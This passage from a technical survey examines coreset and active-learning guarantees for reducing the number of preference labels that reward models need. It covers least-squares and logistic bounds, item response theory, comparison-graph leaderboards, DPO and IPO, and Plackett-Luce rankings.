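When preferences are noisy, a coreset guarantee is useful only if ε is small. A reward model that gives every response the same score needs no labels, and its loss is log 2, or 0.693, per comparison. If every true margin has size 1, the best average loss is about 0.582, so this constant model is within 19 percent of the best. A coreset with ε = 0.1 only guarantees a loss within 22 percent of the best. To guarantee a lower loss than the constant model's on such data, the coreset needs ε below about 0.087.

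Regression has no such label-free starting point because its labels can be arbitrarily large numbers. *Query Complexity of Least Absolute Deviation Regression via Robust Uniform Convergence* (Chen and Dereziński, 2021) notes that any non-trivial regression loss requires at least d labels. The number of labels needed is best understood for least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors.

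*Active Regression via Linear-Sample Sparsification* (Chen and Price, 2017) proves that about d/ε labels are enough for a near-optimal least-squares fit, with no assumption about how the labels relate to the features. It also proves that no method can reduce this number by more than a constant factor, even if the labels are a linear function of the features plus independent Gaussian noise.

Sampling independently by leverage score takes about d log d + d/ε labels. The d log d term comes from repeated draws. If the pool consists of d mutually orthogonal groups of rows, independent draws often land in groups already covered, so reaching every group takes about d log d draws. For 4,096 features, that term is about 34,000, compared with 41,000 for d/ε at ε = 0.1. Chen and Price avoid the d log d term by making each random draw depend on the earlier ones.

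Their result also extends to new items from the same source as the pool. The pool must then be large enough that a model trained on all of it, fully labeled, would generalize well, but the number of labels needed stays at about d/ε. This suits preference data, where a pair of responses costs much less than a label.

### Selecting with and without the labels

*Near-optimal Coresets For Least-Squares Regression* (Boutsidis, Drineas and Magdon-Ismail, 2012) shows with a simple example that the selection has to be random. The paper uses "coreset" in a weaker sense, for a weighted subset whose fit is nearly optimal on the full data. Suppose a fixed rule picks 100 of 1,000 items to label, and the model can predict only one value for all of them. If the 100 chosen items have label 0 and the other 900 have label 1, the model fitted to the subset predicts 0, which gives a squared error of 900 over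 the pool. The best constant prediction is 0.9, with an error of 90.

In general, if a fixed rule picks r of n items without seeing labels, a model trained on those items can have n/r times the smallest possible error. The same can happen with preferences. For example, if all pairs have the same feature difference, annotators might prefer the longer response in every pair the rule picks and the shorter one in all the others.

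Random selection avoids this with high probability for any one set of labels. Boutsidis and colleagues observe that any subset the method draws would still fail on some other set of labels. This risk is acceptable for preference data because annotators' opinions don't depend on the developer's random numbers.

A selection rule that uses the labels doesn't need randomness. Boutsidis and colleagues' main method treats the label as one more feature and deterministically builds a subset of about d/ε² items with a near-optimal fit. In their October 2026 paper, Kong and colleagues call such methods response-aware, in contrast to response-agnostic methods, which choose the subset from the features alone.

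Kong and colleagues propose a response-agnostic rule, Expected Loss Optimal Selection (ELOS), based on the average error instead of the worst case. If the labels are a linear function plus independent noise of variance σ², and the subset's fit gives each chosen item equal weight, its expected squared error over the whole pool is

σ² (n − 2d + Ψ), with Ψ = tr[(Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ)⁻¹].

Here uᵢ is item i's feature vector after a linear change of coordinates that makes the sum of uᵢuᵢᵀ over the pool the identity matrix. The sum in the formula runs over the chosen items only, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Ψ is d when every item is labeled and typically about dn/r for a random subset of r items. The random subset's error therefore exceeds that of the full fit by a fraction of roughly d/r, so keeping the excess to ε again takes about d/ε labels. ELOS looks for a subset with a smaller Ψ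 than a random one. If the true relationship isn't linear, averaging over all directions in which it might depart from a linear function gives the same criterion.

In simulations with 16 features and heavy-tailed data, ELOS had lower error than Boutsidis and colleagues' response-aware method for subsets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 items. It also had the lowest error on 4.2 million chemical-sensor readings and on 515,345 songs whose release year the model had to predict. Seeing the labels in advance therefore gave no advantage in these tests. The test design may partly explain this, because on the real data Kong and colleagues created new labels by shuffling the errors of a full fit, which removes any relationship between the errors and the features. Because ELOS is a fixed rule, the worst case of n/r still applies to it.

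Kong and colleagues caution that their derivation relies on linear least squares, and that similar criteria for logistic regression would generally depend on the unknown parameters. This dependence may matter little for noisy preferences, but it matters a great deal for clear ones. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that label. This product falls by about a fifth between margin 0 and margin 1, from 0.25 to 0.197, and is only 0.007 at margin 5.

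### Losses closer to Bradley-Terry

The Bradley-Terry loss grows linearly for large mistakes, as absolute error does. For regression with absolute error, Chen and Dereziński proved that sampling by Lewis weights needs about d/ε² labels, again with no assumption about the labels. They also proved that no method needs fewer, up to logarithmic factors. Parulekar, Parulekar and Price independently proved nearly the same result in *L1 Regression with Lewis Weights Subsampling* (2021).

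The sample in these proofs is not a coreset, because it can badly underestimate the loss if it misses an outlier, such as a hidden label of a million. But an outlier adds nearly the same amount to the loss at every reasonable θ, so it largely cancels in the difference between the losses at two values of θ. Chen and Dereziński proved that the sample preserves the difference L(θ) − L(θ*) to within εL(θ), where θ* minimizes the pool's loss. Let θ′ be the sample's minimizer. Its sample loss is no higher than that of θ*, so L(θ′) − L(θ*) is at most εL(θ′), and L(θ′) is at most L(θ*)/(1 − ε). A preference label cannot be such an outlier, because flipping it changes the loss only by the size of the margin.

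The lower bound in Parulekar and colleagues' paper uses data that closely resemble noisy preferences. There are d groups of identical items, and each item has a label of 0 or 1. In each group, the probability of a 1 is either ½ + ε or ½ − ε, chosen at random. Predicting the less common label for a group multiplies the absolute error on that group by about 1 + 4ε, so the method has to find the more common label in most groups. Telling the two probabilities apart takes about 1/ε² labels per group.

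The Bradley-Terry loss penalizes a missed preference less on the same data. If annotators prefer one response with probability ½ + δ, scoring both responses equally raises the average loss by only about 2δ². This increase is a fraction ε of the loss when δ is about 0.6√ε, and detecting a preference of that strength takes about 3/ε labels. With this construction, a reward model therefore needs about d/ε labels, as in least squares. This lower bound is far below the label-blind guarantee of dμ/ε² labels, which covers every θ.

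In *Active Linear Regression for ℓp Norms and Beyond*, Musco, Musco and colleagues (2021) proved that about d/ε labels are enough when the loss raises each absolute error to a power p strictly between 1 and 2, compared with d/ε² at p = 1. They also list the logistic bound of dμ²/ε² among results for hidden labels. They describe μ as a property of the data matrix, but Mai and colleagues' definition also includes the labels.

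Another approach is to minimize the squared difference between predicted probabilities and labels. Gajjar, Tai and colleagues (2024) study this in *Agnostic Active Learning of Single Index Models with Linear Sample Complexity*. A single-index model applies a fixed function, here the logistic function, to a weighted sum of features. Using leverage scores to choose about d/ε² pairs to label, they find a θ whose squared error is at most a constant C times the smallest possible, plus ε times the sum of squared margins at the best θ. This holds for arbitrary labels. Some of the same researchers had earlier shown that a guarantee without the added term requires about 2ᵈ labels in the worst case.

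The constant C makes this guarantee weak for noisy preferences. With true margins of size 1, the best squared error is 0.197 per comparison. A constant reward model has an error of 0.25, only 1.27 times as much, so if C is above 1.27, the guarantee allows an error as large as the constant model's. If an AI judge agreed with a linear score on 99 percent of pairs, the ratio would be about 25, and the theorem could be informative.

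### Using limits on the parameters

All these costs grow with d, even if most of the d directions hardly matter. In a November 2026 paper, Gajjar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Leverage Score Sampling for Constrained Active Linear Regression*, reduce them by using known limits on θ. They enclose the permitted values of θ in an ellipsoid, described by a matrix Q, and replace the leverage score with

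zᵢᵀ (Σⱼ zⱼzⱼᵀ + λQ)⁻¹ zᵢ.

This lowers the scores of rows that mainly measure tightly limited directions. The sum of the scores, minimized over suitable ellipsoids, is the effective dimension, which is at most d. One of their simulations uses 60 features and an ellipsoid with six long axes (entries of 0.1 in Q) and 54 short ones (entries of 10). If the features were scaled so that Σⱼzⱼzⱼᵀ is the identity matrix and λ were 1, the scores would add up to 6/1.1 + 54/11, or about 10.

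The number of labels needed for a near-optimal least-squares fit is then about the effective dimension divided by ε² in general, or by ε if the set of permitted parameters is convex. The labels can be arbitrary, but choosing λ requires a rough estimate of the smallest achievable loss. Some non-convex sets need d/ε² labels, such as the paper's example, which allows only +1 or −1 for each parameter.

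The new scores gave the lowest median error at every sample size, both in the simulation and in a test of predicting the temperature at the middle of a heated rod with a 35-coefficient polynomial. With 35 labels, their median loss was 1.24 times the smallest possible, compared with 1.33 for uniform sampling, and the gap narrowed as the number of labels grew.

Limits like these might substantially reduce the cost of labels for a reward model with 4,096 features, but the theorem covers only squared error. The limits would also remove the minimum of d + 1 comparisons for a Bradley-Terry coreset, since the proof of that minimum needs θ to grow without bound.

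### Choosing each pair after seeing earlier labels

Leverage scores and Lewis weights fix the whole list of pairs in advance, so annotators can work on all of them at once. An adaptive method uses the labels it already has to choose the next pair. Musco and colleagues remark that adaptivity seems to help little in regression with arbitrary labels. It can help enormously if the labels follow a known kind of model.

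*Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (Zhou, Price and Nguyen, 2025) gives an example that can easily be restated in terms of preferences. Suppose pair i sets a polite response against a blunt one that is i words shorter, for i from 1 to 1,000. Annotators prefer the blunt response with probability σ(a(i − t)), where t is the number of extra words that politeness is worth and a is between 1 and 2. A developer can find t by binary search, labeling the middle pair several times, discarding half the range, and repeating about ten times. Random sampling needs a number of labels proportional to the pool size, because only the few pairs near t are informative.

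The coreset bounds are useless for this pool. If t is 500 and a is 1, the correctly ordered margins add up to about 250,000 and the wrongly ordered ones to less than 2 on average, so μ is typically above 100,000. Adaptive selection therefore helps most where preferences are clear and μ is large. If all margins are around 1, every pair is about equally informative, so adaptive selection helps less.

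For logistic regression in general, Zhou and colleagues compare their method with the best possible one for the same pool, measuring error as the root-mean-square difference between predicted and true probabilities. If the best method needs m* labels to reach a certain error, they prove that theirs needs about d²(m*)³² labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, and its error may still be up to 34 times as large. They suspect that the true exponent of m* is 1 or 2. Here d is the number of features, so with 4,096 features, d² alone is about 17 million.

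The following table compares the guarantees, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Result | What it measures | Labels needed | Assumptions about the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Price | Squared error | d/ε | None |
| Chen and Dereziński | Absolute error | d/ε² | None |
| Gajjar and colleagues, 2024 | Squared error of probabilities, within a constant factor plus an added term | d/ε² | None |
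| Gajjar and colleagues, 2026 | Squared error with convex limits on θ | Effective dimension/ε | None, but needs a rough estimate of the best loss |
| Mai and colleagues | Bradley-Terry loss at every θ | dμ²/ε² | Finite μ |
| Zhou and colleagues | Error in predicted probabilities | d² × a power of m* | Drawn from a logistic model, with a fresh label for each repeated query |

Zhou and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for every possible θ. It repeatedly picks the item on which the weighted predictions differ most, gets a label, and lowers the weight of each θ according to how badly it predicted that label. The version with the guarantee gets two labels for each item it picks. Suppose the true probability is ½, and nearly all the weight is split equally between a θ that predicts 0 and one that predicts 1. A single label rules out one of them but fits the other, even though both are wrong.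 If the algorithm gets two labels, they differ half the time, which rules out both.

Zhou and colleagues tested a simpler version that collects one label at a time. On artificial data with 100 features, it needed 601 labels to reach 82.5 percent accuracy, compared with 889 for an earlier adaptive method, 961 for random selection and 1,024 for leverage scores. On a dataset of molecules with 166 features, it needed 249 labels to reach 92.5 percent, while the others needed 656 to 762. Leverage scores did no better than random selection on the artificial data, where the items were spread evenly over a cube and so had nearly equal scores.

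Preference data may not meet the assumptions behind the guarantee. An AI judge that always gives the same answer can't provide fresh labels for the same pair, though different annotators can. Real preferences also may not follow a logistic model in the chosen features. A developer who orders labels from a vendor in weekly batches can adapt only between batches, so the binary search's ten steps would take ten weeks.

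## Item scores, rankings and other preference losses

Coreset theorems for logistic regression cover a linear reward model with known features and the Bradley-Terry loss. Many preference models are different. A leaderboard gives each item its own score and uses no features. Annotators sometimes rank four or five responses at once. Some training methods replace the Bradley-Terry loss, and others don't use a reward model. The closest existing coresets for these other models come from educational testing.

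### Test questions as competitors

Item response theory estimates how able the people taking a test are and how hard its questions are, using only a table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, examinee j has ability sⱼ, question i has difficulty bᵢ, and

P(examinee j answers question i correctly) = σ(sⱼ − bᵢ).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with examinees and questions as the competitors. An examinee beats a question by answering it correctly, and the data contain no direct comparisons between examinees.

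The two-parameter model changes the probability to σ(aᵢsⱼ − bᵢ), where a large aᵢ means the question sharply separates strong examinees from weak ones. The three-parameter model adds a chance cᵢ of guessing right, which makes the probability cᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) σ(aᵢsⱼ − bᵢ). On a question with four options, cᵢ is about ¼, so even a very weak examinee gets it right about a quarter of the time.

Nobody observes abilities or difficulties, so the usual fitting procedure alternates between them:

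1. Guess all the parameters.
2. Hold the questions' parameters fixed and fit each examinee's ability.
3. Hold the abilities fixed and fit each question's parameters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

In the two-parameter model, step 3 is a separate logistic regression for each question. Each examinee contributes a row with two features, sⱼ and −1, and the unknowns are aᵢ and bᵢ. *Scalable Learning of Item Response Theory Models* (Frick, Krivošija and Munteanu, 2024) reduces the number of rows by keeping a weighted sample of examinees, drawn with probabilities based mostly on the square roots of their leverage scores.

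Which examinees answer correctly varies from question to question, but this only changes the signs of the rows, so the leverage scores stay the same. One sample of examinees can therefore be used for all the questions, and its size grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. Likewise, if annotators judge the same pairs separately for helpfulness, accuracy and tone, one subset of pairs, chosen without using the labels, can be used for all three reward models.

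However, the method saves no labels in its original setting, because the rows contain ability estimates that the procedure computes from everyone's answers. A reward model with frozen features avoids this problem because its rows are available before any labels are collected.

Frick and colleagues prove that about μ³/ε⁴ examinees are enough for the two-parameter model, up to logarithmic factors. The three-parameter model is harder because its loss is no longer convex. The loss for a strong examinee's wrong answer still grows linearly, but the loss for a weak examinee's correct answer never exceeds log(1/cᵢ), because the examinee might have guessed. The theorem for this model also requires the positive and negative margins to be balanced in number as well as in total. The sample must then contain about μ⁴√n/ε³ of the n examinees in step 3.

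They also bound the change in the parameters, which is closer to what a reward model needs. For the two-parameter model, the total absolute difference between a question's parameters fitted to the coreset and those fitted to all the data is at most

(1 + μ)(2 + 3ε) L / s.

Here L is the smallest loss on the full data, and s is the smallest total absolute margin that parameters with ℓ1 norm 1 can produce. This bound doesn't shrink to zero with ε. At ε = 0, the two losses are identical and have the same minimizer, but the bound is still 2(1 + μ)L/s. This is because the proof bounds the size of each set of parameters separately and adds the two bounds, without using the fact that the two sets are close.

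The bound is too weak to be useful on data like the paper's simulated data. With normally distributed abilities and a μ of 17, the bound at ε = 0 is about 24 for a question of average difficulty. The fitting procedure already limits the difference to at most 17, because it restricts aᵢ to at most 5 and bᵢ to between −6 and 6.

### What the test-score experiments found

In practice, the parameters changed much less. Frick and colleagues tested the method on simulated answers and two real datasets, SHARE (health indicators for older Europeans) and NEPS (test answers from German ninth graders). The table below gives some of their results. The loss error is the relative difference between the smallest losses found with and without the coreset, and the last column is the sum of the average changes in a question's parameters.

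| Data | Examinees | Questions | Examinees kept | Time saved | Loss error | Parameter change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, two-parameter | 50,000 | 500 | 500 | 67% | 4.8% | 0.53 |
| Simulated, two-parameter | 500,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 41% | 0.08% | 0.12 |
| SHARE, two-parameter | 138,997 | 10 | 8,000 | 4% | 1.9% | 0.06 |
| NEPS, two-parameter | 11,532 | 88 | 1,000 | 33% | 2.0% | 0.32 |
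| Simulated, three-parameter | 50,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 80% | 45% | 2.82 |
| Simulated, three-parameter | 50,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 56% | 0.2% | 0.38 |

Most rows show the best of 20 runs. The largest simulation ran only once, taking 3.8 days instead of 6.5. On SHARE, which has only ten questions, building the coreset took about as long as it saved. The three-parameter model needed a much larger share of the examinees. Quite different values of its parameters can also fit the same answers with almost the same loss.

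Five hundred examinees were enough for an error just under 5 percent, but the theoretical guarantees require far more. With μ = 17 and ε = 0.05, μ³/ε⁴ is 786 million examinees. Even dμ/ε², the smaller size that Munteanu and Omlor later proved for logistic regression, is 13,600 before logarithmic factors.

The typical μ for a question in the simulations was 17. The median was about 5 on NEPS and 64 on SHARE. These values are lower bounds because Frick and colleagues computed the ratio of margins only at the fitted parameters. They traced the largest values, which reached about 2,500, to degenerate cases where the model has no best-fitting parameters, such as a question that everyone or no one answered correctly.

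The comparison with uniform sampling is hard to interpret. In initial tests, uniform samples gave parameter errors at least ten times as large as those from leverage-based sampling. When Frick and colleagues took the best of 20 runs for each method, the parameter errors were about equal, but the loss error for uniform samples was about 49 percent on the simulated data. That figure is probably an artifact of scaling, because the loss error in all of these tests is close to half the share of examinees left out. With 5,000 of the 11,532 NEPS students, for example, half the omitted share is 28.3 percent, and the reported error is 28.4 percent. An error of this size would arise if half of the reported loss were computed on the sample without weights to scale it up. The case for leverage-based sampling therefore rests mainly on the initial tests.

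Sampling by Lewis weights performed about as well as the square-root method. A coreset designed for clustering did worse, and on SHARE its loss error stayed at 38 percent whether it kept 500 people or 20,000.

### Leaderboards and comparison graphs

Suppose N items, such as the chatbots on a leaderboard, each have a score and no features. This is a linear reward model with one feature per item. The vector zᵢ for a comparison has +1 in the winner's position, −1 in the loser's, and zeros elsewhere. The comparison graph has a line between two items for each comparison of them.

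If every comparison in this graph is treated as a one-ohm resistor, its leverage score equals the effective resistance between its two items (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026, *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*). This is the resistance of a single resistor that could replace the whole network between those two points. It is low when current has many other routes, in which case the other comparisons already determine most of the difference between the two items' scores. In a connected graph, the leverage scores of all the comparisons add up to N − 1.

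For example, suppose there are two clusters of 100 responses each. Annotators have compared every pair within each cluster once, for a total of 9,900 comparisons, but only one pair across the clusters. Each comparison within a cluster has a leverage score of 0.02. The comparison across the clusters has a leverage score of 1 because no other comparison connects them.

A uniform 10 percent sample misses the bridge 90 percent of the time. Without the bridge, adding a constant to every score in one cluster leaves the sample's loss unchanged, while the pool's loss can grow without limit. If the developer makes 990 draws by leverage score, the chance of missing the bridge is below 1 percent. Lewis weights equal leverage scores in this graph, so they work just as well. Sampling by the square roots of leverage scores misses the bridge about half the time, because it raises the small scores from 0.02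 to 0.14.

This pool is unusable even with the bridge. The bridge is the only comparison between the clusters, so one cluster has a perfect record against the other, and the loss keeps falling as the winning cluster's scores rise. Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2019) give the general condition in *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data*. The scores are finite only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group has beaten the other at least once. Equivalently, the graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison must be strongly connected, meaning that you can get from any item to any other by following the arrows. Ford proved this in 1957.

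In a connected comparison graph, this condition is equivalent to μ being finite, and μ is the largest ratio of wins to losses that any group of items has against the rest. To see why, suppose we sweep a threshold t from the lowest score to the highest, for any choice of scores. A comparison with a correct margin of 3 counts as a win for the items above the threshold while t crosses the 3 units between the two items' scores, and a comparison with a wrong margin of 3 counts as a loss for them over the same distance. The total correct margin M⁺ is therefore the upper group's wins added up over all thresholds, and M⁻ is its losses added up the same way. The ratio M⁺/M⁻ can't exceed the largest ratio of wins to losses at a single threshold. Scores of 1 for the items in the group with the largest ratio and 0 for all the others attain that ratio.

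A chatbot that has won 30 of its 31 comparisons therefore makes μ at least 30, and an undefeated one makes μ infinite. This makes leaderboards with a clear leader hard to compress, even if all the other items are evenly matched.

Adding a second comparison between the clusters, with the opposite result, makes the scores finite if the wins within each cluster form a strongly connected graph. The two comparisons between the clusters act as parallel resistors, so each has a leverage score of ½. A uniform 10 percent sample has a 1 percent chance of keeping both, while 990 draws by leverage score have about an 84 percent chance.

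Adding a prior distribution over the scores also keeps the estimates finite for any data, as Vojnovic and colleagues note, but they show that a weak prior can make the standard fitting algorithm arbitrarily slow. If no comparison between the clusters remains, their relative position comes entirely from the prior.

### How accurate the item scores are

A coreset guarantee concerns the loss, but a leaderboard's users care about the scores. In their October 2026 paper, Han and colleagues bound the error in the scores directly, assuming that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true scores stay within a fixed range. With high probability, the error in the estimated difference between items i and j is at most a constant times

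√(Rᵢⱼ log N) + (log N)²/λ₂

for all pairs simultaneously. Here Rᵢⱼ is the effective resistance between the two items, whether or not annotators compared them directly. The spectral gap λ₂ measures how well connected the whole graph is, and it is small if few comparisons cross some split of the items.

The theorem requires λ₂ to be much larger than (log N)². In the two-cluster example with one bridge, λ₂ is at most 0.02, while (log 200)² is about 28. Raising λ₂ to 28 would take at least 1,400 comparisons between the clusters. Finite scores can exist with far fewer comparisons, but the theorem doesn't cover those cases.

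When N is large, choosing pairs at random satisfies the condition with a small fraction of all possible pairs. Han and colleagues prove that the scores are accurate if every pair has at least a probability p of being chosen and Np is much larger than (log N)². Above that minimum, the probabilities can differ by any amount. For 1,000 items, (log N)² is about 48, so each item needs well over 48 comparisons. The total is more than 24,000 comparisons, about 5 percent of all possible pairs.

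In a well-connected graph that compares each pair at most once, Rᵢⱼ is close to 1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ, where dᵢ is the number of comparisons involving item i. If two evenly matched items each have 100 comparisons against opponents of similar strength, the standard error of their score difference is about 0.28. Comparing each of 1,000 items 100 times takes 50,000 labels, which would cost $65,000 at the low end of the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimated.

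Coreset weights can't reduce the number of labels needed for accurate scores. A weighted sample can have nearly the same effective resistances as the pool because each kept comparison acts as several resistors in parallel. But a comparison with a weight of 10 is still one noisy label, so the scores are less accurate than one would predict from the weighted graph's resistances.

Low resistance between two items also doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the difference in their scores. Han and colleagues give an example structured like a test, in which annotators compare each of two items L times with each of N − 2 others, but never compare the two with each other. The true scores are log 2 and −log 2 for the two items and 0 for the rest. The estimated difference has a random error of about 3/√((N − 2)L) and a bias of about 3/(4L). For N = 10,000 and L = 100, the random error is about 0.003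 and the bias about 0.0075. Adding items reduces the random error but not the bias, because each new item adds another score to estimate from the same small number of comparisons.

All of these results concern a fixed set of items. They don't provide a way to score responses outside the set, which a reward model constantly has to do.

### Hinge and probit losses

Other losses treat large margins differently, which determines how well a small sample can represent each loss. In the table, t is the margin in favor of the preferred response, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

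| Loss | Formula | t = −5 | t = 0 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | log(1 + e⁻ᵗ) | 5.01 | 0.69 | 0.007 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − t) | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Probit | −log Φ(t) | 15.1 | 0.69 | 0.0000003 |
| Squared, with target 1 | (t − 1)² | 36 | 1 | 16 |

The hinge loss needs no new theory. Mai and colleagues proved their theorem for any loss that satisfies three conditions:

- Its slope never exceeds a fixed limit.
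- It stays within a fixed distance of max(0, −t).
- It stays above some positive constant whenever the margin is zero or wrong.

The hinge and Bradley-Terry losses both meet these conditions, so about dμ²/ε² comparisons are enough for either. The sampling probabilities don't depend on the loss, so a developer can buy labels for one sample and use it to train with both losses.

The probit model, which dates back to Thurstone's work in the 1920s, replaces the logistic function with Φ. Its loss grows like t²/2 for large mistakes, so one badly misjudged comparison can account for more of the total than under the logistic model. This growth violates the first two conditions, but a different theorem covers the probit case. Frick and colleagues report that Munteanu, Omlor and Peters built coresets in 2022 for a family of probit models, with sizes that don't depend on n, and measured complexity with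 a version of μ that raises margins to a power. Frick and colleagues add that flipping signs doesn't change the sampling scores in that work either, so comparisons can be selected before they are labeled.

### Training a policy directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, its loss is

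−log σ(β [log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x))]),

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy and β is a positive constant. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with β times the log-ratio log(π/π₀) as the score.

Coreset theorems apply to it after a short reduction if the policy is log-linear, meaning that

π(y|x) = exp(θ·φ(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ exp(θ·φ(x, y′)) over all responses y′.

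The normalizing term Z(x) depends on θ in a complicated way, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt. Subtracting one log-probability from the other therefore removes it:

log π(y₁|x) − log π(y₂|x) = θ·φ(x, y₁) − log Z(x) − θ·φ(x, y₂) + log Z(x) = θ·z,

where z is the difference between the two responses' features. If the starting policy has the same form with parameters θ₀, the loss becomes log(1 + exp(−β(θ − θ₀)·z)). This is logistic regression with β(θ − θ₀) as the parameters. DPO thus has the same Lewis weights and the same μ as a linear reward model with these features. Since a coreset is accurate at every parameter setting, one sample also works for every value of β.

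If the starting policy isn't log-linear in these features, each margin includes a known offset, log(π₀(y₁|x)/π₀(y₂|x)). Treating the offset as one more feature turns the problem back into logistic regression, with d + 1 features. Flipping a label reverses the sign of every feature, including the offset, so the coreset can still be selected without seeing the labels.

The cancellation also removes information about the policy's behavior. Suppose a prompt has three responses with θ·φ equal to 2, 1 and 0. The policy chooses them 67, 24 and 9 percent of the time. If the third value rises to 5, the policy chooses that response 94 percent of the time. The log-ratio of the first two probabilities is still 1, so the loss on a comparison between those two responses doesn't change.

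Language models don't fit this reduction, even if training changes only their last layer. They generate a response one token at a time, and each token's probability has its own normalizing term that depends on the preceding text. After the first token where two responses differ, their preceding text differs too, so these terms no longer cancel. The coreset guarantee for the log-linear model of DPO therefore doesn't extend to DPO on an actual language model.

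### The squared loss

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) in 2023. It uses the same difference of log-ratios but pulls it toward a fixed target c. For a log-linear policy, the loss is ((θ − θ₀)·z − c)², so training is ordinary least squares. The squared loss violates Mai and colleagues' conditions, but the results for least squares apply once the normalizing terms cancel. Chen and Price proved that about d/ε labels are enough for a near-optimal fit, whatever values the labels take.

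A coreset accurate at every θ can also be built before labeling. If the target is added to each row as an extra column, the squared loss becomes a sum of squared inner products with these longer rows, and sampling by their leverage scores preserves it at every θ. The new leverage score of comparison i is its old score hᵢ plus rᵢ²/E, where rᵢ is its error in the best fit and E is the total squared error of that fit.

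Without labels, rᵢ is unknown, but it can't be very large. The squared predictions of the best fit add up to at most nc², so the prediction for comparison i has a square of at most hᵢnc², and rᵢ² is at most 2c² + 2hᵢnc². Let ρ be E/(nc²), the best loss as a fraction of the starting policy's loss. The new leverage score is then at most

(1 + 2/ρ) hᵢ + 2/(ρn).

Sampling by a mixture of the old leverage scores and uniform probabilities therefore gives a coreset of about d/(ρε²) comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

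The number 1/ρ plays the role that μ plays for the Bradley-Terry loss, but it is usually much less of a problem. If every true margin has size 1, ρ is about 0.79 even with perfect features. ρ can also stay well above zero when the data are separable. Suppose a pool has two pairs whose responses differ in length by 1 and 10 units, and annotators prefer the longer response in both. The Bradley-Terry loss can approach zero, so μ is infinite. The squared loss stays above zero because no single θ gives both pairs a margin of c, and ρ is 0.40.

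*Coresets for Near-Convex Functions* (Tukan, Maalouf and Feldman, 2020) gives a more general method. It encloses the parameter settings with a small total loss in an ellipsoid and uses the ellipsoid's axes to bound the sensitivities. Its listed applications include the hinge loss, logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, and regression with errors raised to any positive power. For squared error, its bound on the total sensitivity is about d², while leverage scores add up to only d. With d = 4,096 features, the general method would require thousands of times as many comparisons as leverage-score sampling.

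### Rankings of several responses

When annotators rank K responses, the usual model is Plackett-Luce. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a remaining response is proportional to the exponential of its score. With two responses, Plackett-Luce is the same as the Bradley-Terry model.

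If t₂, …, t_K are the margins of the top response over each of the others, the loss for the first choice is

log(1 + e^(−t₂) + … + e^(−t_K)).

This loss depends on several margins at once, so the theorems for logistic regression and hinge-like losses don't apply directly. Comparing it with pairwise losses partly solves this problem. The loss for the first choice is at most the sum of the K − 1 Bradley-Terry losses for the same margins, because multiplying out the terms (1 + e^(−tₖ)) gives everything inside the logarithm above, plus any cross terms, which are positive. It is also at least as large as the largest of those losses, so it is at least 1/(K − 1) of their sum. The same argument works for each later choice.

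The loss of a whole ranking is therefore within a factor of K − 1 of the total Bradley-Terry loss of its pairs. For three responses with equal scores, the ranking loss is log 6, or 1.79, and the pairs' total is 3 log 2, or 2.08. A ranking's sensitivity is thus at most K − 1 times the largest share of the total Bradley-Terry loss that its pairs could account for. With K = 4, sampling by pairwise sensitivities would need at most about three times as many draws to estimate the loss at any one θ. A coreset must be accurate at every θ, and proving that would take a further argument about how much the ranking loss can vary with θ.

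A developer can also split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and train with the Bradley-Terry loss. The ordinary coreset theorems then apply, even though labels from the same ranking aren't independent, because those theorems hold for any set of labels. But sampling pairs saves less annotation than the sample size suggests, because annotators may have to read almost every group of responses if the pairs come from many different rankings.

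*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the Plackett-Luce loss to learn more from each label. Annotators tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger, but some people are faster than others. The method therefore ranks each annotator's comparisons separately by response time and uses the margins as the scores in the loss. A fictitious last entry with a score of 0 pushes all the margins above zero. When a ranking contains only one comparison, the loss is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can include labels that have no response times.

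In tests on artificial data with simulated response times, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83 percent as many comparisons as Bradley-Terry training to match its performance. It needed fewer because response times give extra information about each choice, which a coreset doesn't use. Combining the two methods would mean selecting whole rankings, because dropping one comparison from a ranking changes the loss for the others. Weighting individual comparisons therefore can't reproduce the loss on the full pool.

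## Subset selection for neural reward models

In a linear reward model, each comparison has a fixed vector zᵢ, so every margin is linear in θ. Developers usually train the whole language model instead, which changes the features as well as their weights. This leaves no fixed matrix from which to compute leverage scores or Lewis weights, and coresets in the strict sense stop being useful.

Suppose the network is large enough to fit any set of labels on the pool, and no two comparisons in the pool are the same. If a subset leaves out comparison i, then for any t > 0 some parameter setting gives comparison i a margin of −t and every other comparison a margin of t. At that setting, the pool's loss is more than t, while the subset's loss is its total weight times log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which goes to zero as t grows. A subset that is accurate at every parameter setting must therefore contain the whole pool.

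Selection methods for neural networks give up accuracy at every parameter setting. Most of them assume instead that similar items have similar losses.

### Sampling from clusters

*Data-Efficient Learning via Clustering-Based Sensitivity Sampling* (Axiotis, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2024) presents a four-step method that starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that a pretrained network computes for each item. Similar items get similar numbers.

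1. Group the embeddings into k clusters.
2. Compute the current model's loss on the item nearest the center of each cluster.
3. Estimate the loss of every other item as the loss at its center plus a constant Λ times its squared distance from the center.
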